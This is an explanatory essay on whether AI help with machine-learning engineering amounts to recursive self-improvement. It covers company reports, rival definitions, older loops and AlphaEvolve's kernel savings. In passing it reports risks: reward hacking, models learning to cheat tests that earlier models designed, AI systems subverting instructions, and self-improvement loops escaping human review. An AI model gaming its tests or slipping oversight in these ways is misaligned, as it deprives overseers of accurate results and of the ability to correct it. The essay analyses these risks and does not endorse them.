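# Separating AI self-improvement from ordinary automation of machine-learning engineering

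## How AI models are built and which parts of the work AI now does

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965, but it remained a thought experiment for decades because people did all the work of building AI systems. Machine-learning engineering is the more ordinary work of building, running, debugging and speeding up the code that trains and serves models. AI systems now do a good deal of it. Researchers disagree about whether this is the early part of Good's loop or whether engineers have simply gained a very good tool. Compilers, for example, speed up the people who write the next compilers, but this has not led to runaway improvement. The answer depends largely on which parts of the work AI has taken over.

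### The stages of building a model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment (token) that could come next. Building a model means finding good values for the weights and then making the result cheap and reliable to run.

*When AI builds itself*, by Claude developer Anthropic, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea. In practice, an engineering task comes with a stated goal and a measurable score, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. In research, somebody has to choose the goal, design an experiment that bears on it, and interpret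 a result that may mean several things.

Building a model starts with data, which includes web pages, books, code and text that other models wrote. Removing duplicates and junk is engineering, but finding out which mixture of sources makes a better model is research. Teams usually study this by training small models on different mixtures. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI already curates or creates better training data for the next generation of models. They point to "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering and whose worked solutions can serve as training text.

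The next step is to choose the architecture, meaning the layout of the network, and the training algorithm. Current frontier models all use the Transformer, a design from 2017, so most choices concern variations on it, such as how many layers to use or how large a step to take when adjusting the weights. An engineer implements a variant correctly and tries a range of settings, while a researcher decides which variant is worth the computing time and judges whether a gain in a small model will hold up in a far larger one. According to Genewein and colleagues, efficiency gains come largely from many small changes that add up, and small, testable changes suit AI agents well, agents being models that can run commands, read the results and continue on their own. Agents now write and run the code for such experiments, but they do little of the choosing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports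 that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of agents' output in the company's data up to August 2026.

In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens. For each one, the training program takes the probability p that the model assigned to the correct next token, computes a penalty of −log p, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, during which chips fail and the penalty sometimes jumps for no obvious reason. Restoring a broken run is engineering, but deciding whether a jump is harmless or whether to abandon the run takes research judgement. AI agents now monitor and repair runs. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes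 to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. The company estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days.

A freshly pretrained model can continue text but is unreliable at carrying out tasks. Reinforcement learning improves this by having the model attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt with a grader, and making the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Running thousands of attempts in parallel on sealed-off computers is a large engineering job. Deciding what to reward is a hard research problem, because training will reinforce any trick that exploits a flaw in the grader (reward hacking). Models have done some of the grading for years, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model judges answers against written principles. The code that supports these training runs counts as research and infrastructure code, which was the largest category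 of agents' output at OpenAI in January 2026 and has grown since.

Developers evaluate models throughout this work. Running a fixed test on each new version of a model is routine, but deciding what to test and whether a good score shows a real ability takes judgment. AI does some of the evaluation. A Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions at Anthropic succeeded, and OpenAI uses an agent-based classifier for the same purpose. Some of the figures on how useful AI is to AI developers therefore depend on an AI's judgments, and any bias in those judgments would affect the figures.

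Serving a finished model means running it for users quickly, cheaply and without interruption. This is nearly all engineering, though finding an approximation that halves the cost and loses little quality can be a research project. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up work that would have been done anyway.

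AI chips run small programs called kernels, each of which carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication. Training and serving repeat a few such operations an enormous number of times, so a faster kernel lowers the cost of both. Inventing a new algorithm for an operation is research, while tuning an existing one is engineering. Tuning is unusually easy to score because the output is either right or wrong and the speed can be measured. Agents now write and tune kernels, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs by trial and selection, has also found improvements to chip circuits.

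### Where agents stop and people take over

Real development does not follow this sequence neatly. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks under six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. It does not sort them by stage of training because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, recur at every stage and others fit none. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the same six phases and found growth in every one between January and August 2026, with notable rises in technical help and the monitoring of runs. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August under human supervision, and did not work fully autonomously in any area the company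 measured.

Anthropic tests each new Claude release on a goal the company sets, which is to make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not translate into a real-world training speedup.

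The other test looks much more like research. Agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Because the floor and ceiling were set from the start, the problem already resembled an engineering task, which is probably a good part of why the agents did so well.

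Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. The main outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), they found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, and saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon matter more. This agrees with the companies' own accounts, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of the finding on trust.

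### Labour, experiment compute and training compute

Progress in AI has three inputs. The first is researchers' labour, which supplies ideas, code and judgement. The second is experiment compute, the computing power a company uses to test ideas, usually on models smaller than the one it plans to release. The third is training compute, which is used for the final training run. Labour and experiment compute together produce better algorithms, which yield more capability from each unit of training compute.

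Genewein and colleagues put rough numbers on the growth. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, and spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, improves about threefold. Multiplied together,

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". Each factor is uncertain, and they say the true rate may be higher. The third factor is the one that AI can most directly affect by doing the work of researchers. The other two depend on factories, power supply and investors.

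An agent that writes code substitutes for labour but does not by itself provide the chips to run that code. If ten times as many experiments are ready to run on the same stock of chips, most of them have to wait, or each has to be smaller. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may grow more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its available compute had also grown a lot since 2025, so the record is weak evidence of the effect of agents alone. OpenAI's restriction of work on Astra, its most capable model, that month is more informative. Computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers moved enough work to other models to offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, though perhaps less valuable ones.

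Agents can still get more out of a fixed number of chips by writing faster kernels or stopping hopeless experiments early. Some improvements need little compute for experiments, and many of these are changes to the software around a model.

### Scaffolds and weights

A model on its own takes in text and produces text. To act as an agent, it needs a scaffold, or harness, which is the code, prompts and tools around the model. The scaffold gives the model a task and the relevant files, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the output to it. The scaffold also determines what stays in the model's limited working memory, when to retry, and which of several attempts to keep.

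Rewriting an agent's scaffold changes how the agent works without changing the underlying model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent rewrites another's code, tests the new version on a set of AI research and engineering tasks, and keeps it if the score on hidden data goes up. The rewrites improve the search policy and the handling of memory. The models, Claude Opus 4.7 for the rewriting and Gemini 3 Flash for the tasks, stay the same throughout.

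Changing the weights means further training. For a large model, this costs far more than changing the scaffold, and it can alter what the model is able to do inside any scaffold. It is also harder to inspect, because a person can read a new scaffold line by line but can't read a few billion new numbers that way. A gain from a better scaffold may shrink or vanish when a different model is used, and it can draw only on abilities the model already has or can work out as it runs. How far such gains can go is an open question. A better scaffold can also lead to better weights later, if a developer uses the improved agent to build the next model. Srikanth and colleagues call their loop recursive self-improvement even though it changes no weights, a usage that stricter definitions exclude.

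### Why the difference matters for risk

Suppose a safety team needs four months to test each new model for dangerous abilities, and a new generation arrives every year. If each generation helps to build the next one faster, and the gap falls to six months and then to three, the team will still be testing one model when its successor arrives. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict many years' worth of progress, measured at the current rate, within months. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Anthropic worries that the rare misaligned behaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors.

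Ordinary automation behaves differently, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows why. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole goes faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With p at 90% and s at 10, the gain is about 5.3×. Raising s to 100 brings it to about 9.2×, but no value of s brings it past 10×, because the remaining tenth of the work still takes as long as before. Anthropic has seen this effect itself, as human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. The company still argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good judgement about what to research, because each person now steers far more work. That argument supports a large gain, but doesn't by itself show that the gain will compound. For that, the share of work left to people has to keep shrinking, or each new model has to make the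 next easier to build in some other way.

Mistakes in either direction are harmful. Treating a faster kernel as the start of runaway self-improvement could lead a careful developer to stop useful work, and Anthropic warns that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Treating a real self-improvement loop as just another productivity tool could use up the time people still have to test it or stop it. Such a loop may not be obvious while it is happening. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance and calls the existing evidence insufficient. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions, because benchmark scores may not show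 whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

A speedup that levels off can also be dangerous. Reviewing a risk report by Anthropic in May, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. If progress became ten times faster and then stopped accelerating, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

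## What counts as recursive self-improvement: the definitions and the dispute

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) now covers a program that edits its own code, a company whose models help build its next models, and an AI that builds its successor with no human involvement. These differ considerably in how fast each could proceed and who could stop it. The definitions go back to 1965, and most of the older ones describe a machine quite unlike a large language model.

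### Machines that redesign themselves

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

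These premises don't establish the conclusion, because a machine that designs better than people do may still be unable to improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied most of the missing argument in *The Singularity* (2010). If people managed to build the first such machine, a better designer than people should be able to build a better one, as long as the method of building it can still be improved. Good's conclusion also requires the gains to stay large. If each gain were half the previous one, the machines' abilities could run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, with every machine designing a better one but none reaching 2.

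Good left the mechanism open. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, specified one in 2003, which he named the Gödel machine. One part of the program acts on the world to collect reward, while another part searches for mathematical proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the reward, the known facts about the environment and the machine's own code. The machine rewrites itself only after it has proved that

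expected reward from switching to the new code now > expected reward from continuing to search.

A Gödel machine can replace any of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it proves that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. The value of continuing already counts better rewrites that the machine might find later, so a switch that meets this condition is the best choice available, given the axioms. But very few useful rewrites would meet it. Some have no proof, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and for realistic programs and environments the remaining proofs are too hard to find in practice. Recent agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine keep the name but replace the proof with a test on benchmark tasks.

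Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave "recursive self-improvement" the meaning that many people in AI safety still use. In 2008 he described an AI instance "rewriting your own source code in RAM", which means changing the algorithm it is running on. People can improve their knowledge and tools, but they can't edit the basic workings of the brain, which came from evolution. For Yudkowsky, recursion begins when an AI can treat its own way of thinking as a problem to solve, and so becomes its own designer. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* gives the example of a model that notices its working memory is too small for research and enlarges it directly. Yudkowsky thought that such a system would almost certainly improve very fast.

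In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes three terms. He uses "self-modification" for a program that changes its own code without getting better, such as a virus that rewrites itself to avoid detection. "Self-improvement" means tuning within a fixed method, as when a genetic algorithm adjusts its parameters toward a well-understood goal, and it tends to have diminishing returns. He reserves "recursive self-improvement" for software that can repeatedly replace its whole algorithm with a different one, with each version better than the original at producing later versions. He knew of no working example. The last condition in this definition matters most for what follows, because a program can get better at its task for years without getting better at improving itself.

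### Improvement spread over a research system

Schmidhuber, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy all put the loop inside a single program. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that the real loop runs through a whole research system of people, models and specialized tools. He starts with automatic differentiation. Training a network requires calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error. Researchers used to derive the formulas for this by hand for every family of models, until the software library Theano and its successors automated the work. This let far more people try far more ambitious networks. Some of the resulting AI now writes code, tunes settings and generates kernels for the next round of research.

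Drexler calls this feedback "human-mediated" and thinks it has already begun. No single tool has to be general or understand itself, because people and software can coordinate many narrow tools. He writes that removing one bottleneck brings only a small gain, while removing all of them would mean a revolution. His definition is very broad, though. If the loop includes automatic differentiation, which is ordinary calculus in software, it also includes much of the history of computing.

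Genewein and colleagues describe the same feedback in more abstract terms. AI speeds up AI research, which makes it possible to run more or better AI systems, and these may speed up research again. They expect the largest effect if AI takes over the research completely, but they allow for AI doing only part of it. They also expect frictions to slow the growth at some unknown point, giving it an S-shaped curve.

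OpenAI also uses the term broadly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the company's goal as AI that helps develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI systems to increasingly help improve their successors, Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. On this reading, RSI comes in degrees, so OpenAI could write that it saw "early signs" of RSI in its current systems (quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*) and publish data on its "progress toward RSI" while people still set its research priorities.

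Fortune (2026) covered the same announcement a day after Help Net Security and described RSI as AI designing and building the next generation "with little human intervention". Depending on which article they read, readers would think OpenAI was already some way into the process or had hardly started.

The narrow definition requires AI to improve itself without human involvement. Anthropic associates "full" recursive self-improvement with systems that can fully build their own successors. *RSI Is the New AGI* summarizes three futures that Anthropic sketches. Anthropic thinks the most likely one is a large speedup short of full RSI, in which AI-aided engineering keeps accelerating but people stay in control of model research. AI becomes capable of improving itself only in another, more extreme future.

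Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely, for models that keep learning after their developers have finished training them. This is a different property, because a model can keep learning without getting better at building AI, for example by learning a customer's filing system over several months.

Google's leaders used the term in several of these ways within a few weeks. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and the model working together on the next version, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. In Kantrowitz's interview *Sundar Pichai*, from the same month, Google's chief executive spoke of "RSI loops along with AI researchers" and said the company was still "pretty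 far from the end state". Pichai's phrase "RSI loops" could describe many small loops inside one human-led project. Vihan Jain, who leads RSI work at Google DeepMind, gave a more concrete sign, writing that the process speeds up when a team that trains models stops asking for raw chips and asks for a quota of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new flagship model.

DeepMind's own safety report on Argon, which rests on a survey of 12 senior staff, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. ixbt's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) contrasts this finding with Brin's claim. The safety report notes that Argon scored above the company's earlier trend and attributes this to more investment and computing power. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the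 company's models (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). He was speaking later and about more models, so he doesn't strictly contradict the safety report. His statement is easily compatible with the report if "self-improvement" means only that Gemini helps to build Gemini, but the report gives no support for a loop that speeds itself up.

### The dispute over the word

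Lermen objects to calling automated AI research RSI. He grants that each new generation of AI may be better at AI research and that progress could be rapid. But he argues that the consequences differ from those of the system Yudkowsky had in mind, and that the shared name encourages people to apply conclusions about one to the other.

Much of Lermen's argument is that a present-day model has no special insight into its own weights. It may be able to detect that it loses track of long tasks, but that doesn't tell it which weights to change. An automated researcher would therefore do roughly what human researchers do, such as collecting data, tuning settings, building training environments and checking whether scores go up. Lermen expects this to be slower than direct self-editing and to go wrong more easily, for instance because a more capable new generation learns to cheat in training environments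 that a less capable generation designed.

The difference also matters for the AI's goals. A system that understood its own workings could probably see how they encode its preferences, and could try to preserve those preferences through each rewrite. Automated researchers that train an opaque successor would face the same alignment problem people face now, and the goals could drift further with each generation. Lermen thinks people eventually lose control in both cases, and that automated researchers might one day find more interpretable architectures that make the original kind of RSI possible.

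Drexler replies, in effect, that the old picture was right about the feedback, though wrong about the mechanism. Better AI makes AI research easier, and this can drive progress whether or not any program reads its own source code. Genewein and colleagues likewise base their account of runaway growth on the feedback alone. This seems the stronger position on speed. Transparency would help a system improve itself, but so would a hundred thousand opaque AI researchers working around the clock, and nobody has shown which would be faster. Lermen's point about goals still holds, because it concerns what the loop produces and would apply at any speed.

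Current systems are also harder to classify than the dispute suggests. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold edits part of the program it runs on, much as Yudkowsky described, but it doesn't change the model weights, which account for most of its reasoning.

The choice of definition now affects how forecasts are read and what a law might ban. Hindustan Times reports that Gladstone AI, a consultancy, interviewed researchers at leading laboratories and found that most expected RSI within three to twelve months. That forecast was startling under Anthropic's definition but had already come true under Drexler's. Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, announced a bill in September to ban self-improving AI, according to ixbt. A ban with a broad definition could cover the coding assistants that every AI company uses daily, while one limited to systems that improve without human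 involvement might cover nothing that exists.

### Four questions

Two surveys from 2026 try to organize the research literature. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers by what the system improves and by who or what validates the improvement. The system may improve its behaviour once deployed (393 papers), its weights through training (340), the evaluator that decides what counts as better (318), or the research process itself (139). The remaining 60 papers deal with theory and safety. For validation, a person may review every change, an automatic test may approve changes while people audit the results, or the system may generate, check and apply its own changes with no human review.

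The survey separates "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from "open-ended" RSI, in which it also changes the standard or the mechanism that improves it. Nearly all the papers fall on the bounded side: they use an automatic test, and people audit the outcome. The counts are approximate because the collection is a sample, one person classified the papers, and unpublished work inside the laboratories is missing.

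Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the grid also does not record whether one gain led to the next. A system that improves its answers, then its evaluator and then its research methods appears in three separate boxes. They mention automated research systems with "scientific amnesia", whose results improve from one project to the next but which build up no knowledge of method. The second survey, a preprint also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, focuses on how one gain leads to another. In it, Wen and colleagues (2026) define RSI as turning gains in an AI system into a stronger capacity to produce later gains, and they warn that repeated optimization alone does not establish it.

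*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of repetition without that connection. In each round, automated attackers look for prompts that make a model behave unsafely, a search finds a training recipe that fixes the weaknesses, and the retrained model becomes the next target. The model gets safer, but the procedure that improves it stays the same. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their use of "recursive" as bounded.

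The definitions disagree over four questions, although none of these authors poses them as a set. The *target* question is whether the process improves something that people or machines use to build AI. The *carry-over* question is whether the gain helps to make the next gain. The *direction* question is who chooses the goals and judges the results. The *strength* question is whether each gain is large enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding another.

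| Definition | Target | Carry-over | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Machine design | Required | Machine designs | Asserted as a result |
| Schmidhuber | The machine's own code | Possible, not required | Machine chooses, people set the reward | Not required |
| Yudkowsky | The algorithm the AI runs on | Required | AI | Predicted, not required |
| Yampolskiy | The program's own algorithm | Required, many times over | Program | Not required |
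| Drexler | The research system | Required | People may direct | Not required |
| OpenAI, as in Help Net Security | Later AI systems | Required | People may direct | Not required |
| Anthropic, "full" RSI | Successor models | Implied | AI | Not required |
| Chen and colleagues, open-ended RSI | The system and its standard of success | Not recorded | AI | Open-ended in principle |
| Wen and colleagues | An AI system | Required | Left open | Not required |

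Most of the disagreement is about direction. Hardly anyone makes strength part of the definition, though a contributor to the forum discussion *Sparks of RSI?* holds that improvement shouldn't count if it never goes far beyond present civilization.

A sensible minimum definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires both target and carry-over. Without carry-over, every optimization loop would qualify. If the definition also required that no people be involved, it would exclude a very fast loop with a few nominal supervisors, which is one of the cases people worry about most. If it included strength, nobody could be sure RSI was happening until it was well advanced.

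### Older loops that did not run away

Programmers often write a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, in the same language that it compiles. Suppose an engineer adds a new optimization. The old compiler turns the new source into a working but slow program. That program compiles the same source again and produces a faster copy of itself. A third pass produces a file identical to the second, and the developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, check for this match to catch errors. Further passes add no speed because the fast copy applies the same optimizations as the slow one. Compilers do help build AI, since training software is compiled with them, but a faster compiler contributes only slightly to the next improvement. A person still has to devise the next optimization, and the faster compiler only shortens the wait for code to compile.

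Neural architecture search gets closer to AI that designs AI. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained a small network to propose layouts for other networks. They built and trained each proposed network and used its accuracy as the reward for the small network. Their main image experiment tested 12,800 layouts on 800 graphics processors. This automated part of AI development, but the winning network recognizes images and has no role in proposing the next layout, so its gains don't carry over to further AI design unless researchers find another use for it. People also chose the available components and how to score the layouts.

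AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, has strong carry-over but the wrong target. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses these estimates to look ahead and find better moves than the network would alone. Training then pushes the network toward those moves, and the improved network guides a better search, so each gain feeds directly into the next. In chess, AlphaZero went from random play to beating Stockfish, a champion program, in about four hours. But it could not use this skill to write a better training algorithm, and its progress flattened out. It also had a perfect measure of success, because the rules of chess determine who has won.

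Chip design is the hardest of these cases to dismiss. Engineers lay out processors with software that runs on earlier processors, and a faster chip lets the software handle a larger design. This meets both the target and carry-over criteria, since AI runs on the resulting chips, and the loop has run for decades. It produced enormous growth, but people directed it and had to keep adding effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The design tools improved every year, but not enough to offset the rising difficulty of the work.

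### Whether a difference of degree matters

A sceptic can argue from these examples that people have always used tools to make better tools, and that nothing marks the point at which an improved tool becomes a self-improver. AI that writes training code would then extend an old process, perhaps making it faster.

The economist Robin Hanson made a version of this argument in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He cited Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early shared documents in the 1960s to make people better at building such tools. Hanson argued that if tools that improve toolmaking lead to explosive growth, Engelbart's group should have pulled far ahead of everyone else, and it never did. Yudkowsky answered that the tools were not recursive enough, because they sped up a small part of the work and didn't change the brains that did the inventing.

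That answer makes the difference one of degree, but a difference of degree can still decide the outcome, even though each step would look like a little more of the same automation. Under Amdahl's law, cutting the share of work left to people from 10% to 1% raises the limit on the overall speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold. When that share reaches zero, human labour no longer sets any limit, and the pace depends on chips and on how long experiments take to run.

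Carry-over also affects whether progress speeds up. A compiler that makes training 20% cheaper gives a laboratory a one-time gain, after which progress continues at its old rate from a higher level. If that saving also makes the next one easier to find, the rate goes up. The older cases show that an improvement loop can exist for decades without runaway growth. But each of them had carry-over for at most a step or two, improved something other than AI development, or depended on a growing number of people, so they are weak evidence about a loop with none of these limits.

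Who directs the work matters even if it has no effect on speed. When people choose the goals and approve the changes, they can stop the process and may notice that a new model has learned to cheat its tests. Without them, AI systems that may themselves be unreliable have to do the checking. At Google, a person still checks every change before release, according to ixbt. How much protection this gives depends on how well the reviewers understand what they approve, which can't be measured by counting approvals.

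## AI that speeds up training code, kernels and chips

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent for improving programs, runs on the Gemini language models and has made Gemini slightly faster to train. Chen and colleagues list it among the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure for developing AI. Google has published enough detail to estimate the size of this feedback and how much of the work people still did.

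### How AlphaEvolve searches for a better program

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system in which AI searches for programs that do well on criteria set by people. An engineer writes an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. For a kernel, the score could be the negative of its running time. The engineer also supplies a first program, which can be crude but must work, and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change.

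AlphaEvolve keeps a database of the programs it has tried and their scores. In each round it draws one program to modify and a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores and the engineer's instructions. A Gemini model answers with edits, each pairing a passage of the old code with its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the result and adds promising programs to the database. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many suggestions using little compute, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones.

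AlphaEvolve's database keeps the best program of each of several kinds, including kinds that currently score worse, and lets separate groups of programs develop mostly apart. A search that always edited the best program so far would soon get stuck on variations of one idea. AlphaEvolve runs easy tests on new programs first, and only the promising ones go on to harder tests, which can take around 100 hours of computing time per program.

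Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time on a matrix-multiplication problem. Results got worse when the model always started from the initial program, and when a single small model replaced the mixture of Gemini models. They also got worse without a feature that amounts to a tiny self-improvement loop, in which the model suggests changes to the instructions in its own prompts and AlphaEvolve evolves these alongside the programs. But a person still has to write the evaluator, and AlphaEvolve mostly can't handle problems that lack an automatic one.

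### What it saved at Google

The result most relevant to self-improvement concerns a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The chip handles a large multiplication in smaller blocks, or tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix shapes and the hardware. Engineers either search for a good size whenever the shapes change, which interrupts their work, or spend months writing a rule that picks one. Google's team used AlphaEvolve to look for a better rule. They collected matrix shapes from real use, ran AlphaEvolve on real chips to optimize the rule for half of them, and used the other half to check that the rule worked on new shapes.

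The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written, and it cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Together, these figures imply how much of the training time the kernel took up. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of the work runs s times faster, the new time is (1 − f) + f/s of the old one, so the share saved is

f − f/s = f(1 − 1/s).

With s = 1.23, the bracket is about 0.187, so a saving of 0.01 gives f ≈ 0.01/0.187, or about 5%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5% of the training time. The estimate is rough, because anything between 0.5% and 1.5% rounds to 1%, so f could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. But even 8% would be a small maximum saving, and each further speedup of the same kernel would save less. A second 23% speedup would save only about 0.8%.

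Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year. At that rate, the field gains 1% roughly every three days, and a developer would need about 110 separate 1% savings to match a year's progress.

AlphaEvolve also sped up attention, the step in a Transformer where each token draws on information from other tokens. It edited low-level code that a compiler had already optimized, and made the attention kernel of one heavily used model 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. The model was running for users, so this gain lowers the cost of serving rather than of training. Novikov and colleagues don't report the kernel's share of the running time. If it was 20%, the faster kernel would have cut total running time by just under 5%.

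The largest gain in absolute terms may be in Google's data centres, which waste capacity when a machine runs out of memory but still has idle processors, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for deciding where each job should go. If a job needs a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine scores

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and higher-scoring machines get priority. A machine on which c and m are both 0.5 scores −3, while one on which they are 0.2 and 0.8 scores −5.25. The formula thus favours machines where the job would use up both resources at a similar rate. Google tested it in a simulator and then rolled it out everywhere, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. But those resources run all of Google's services, so only part of the gain goes to AI development.

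AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, the TPUs. Designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google put the change into an upcoming chip. However, the ordinary design software that engineers run at a later stage found the same simplification independently, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

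A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists many more uses. Google regularly uses the system to design the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describes a "counterintuitive" circuit that went into the chip, though he gives no figure for what it saved. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

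Klarna's result is hard to compare with Gemini's 1%, though it looks far better. At Google, AlphaEvolve changed one rule in one kernel that experts had already tuned, while Klarna optimized a whole model, which may have had much more room for improvement. Google DeepMind gives no new figure for Gemini's training, which would help most in judging whether the feedback is growing.

### An early loop or a good optimizer

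Google uses the improved kernel to train Gemini, and later Gemini models can run later versions of AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve improved the kernel by choosing better tile sizes, which is ordinary engineering. The gain did not come from its best-known discovery, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

People chose the kernel, wrote the evaluator and decided to deploy the result. Their role has changed little as the system has spread. Google began offering AlphaEvolve to cloud customers in a private preview in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, later updated). Customers still have to supply working code and define the measures of success, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system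 to computing on encrypted data, and there too a programmer first writes the instructions, the initial program and the evaluator.

Nobody measured whether the faster training helped AlphaEvolve find better results. Google could have tested this by running AlphaEvolve with a model that benefited from the faster training and with one that did not, then comparing what each found. Novikov and colleagues say only that the gains are "moderate" and that the feedback loops take months.

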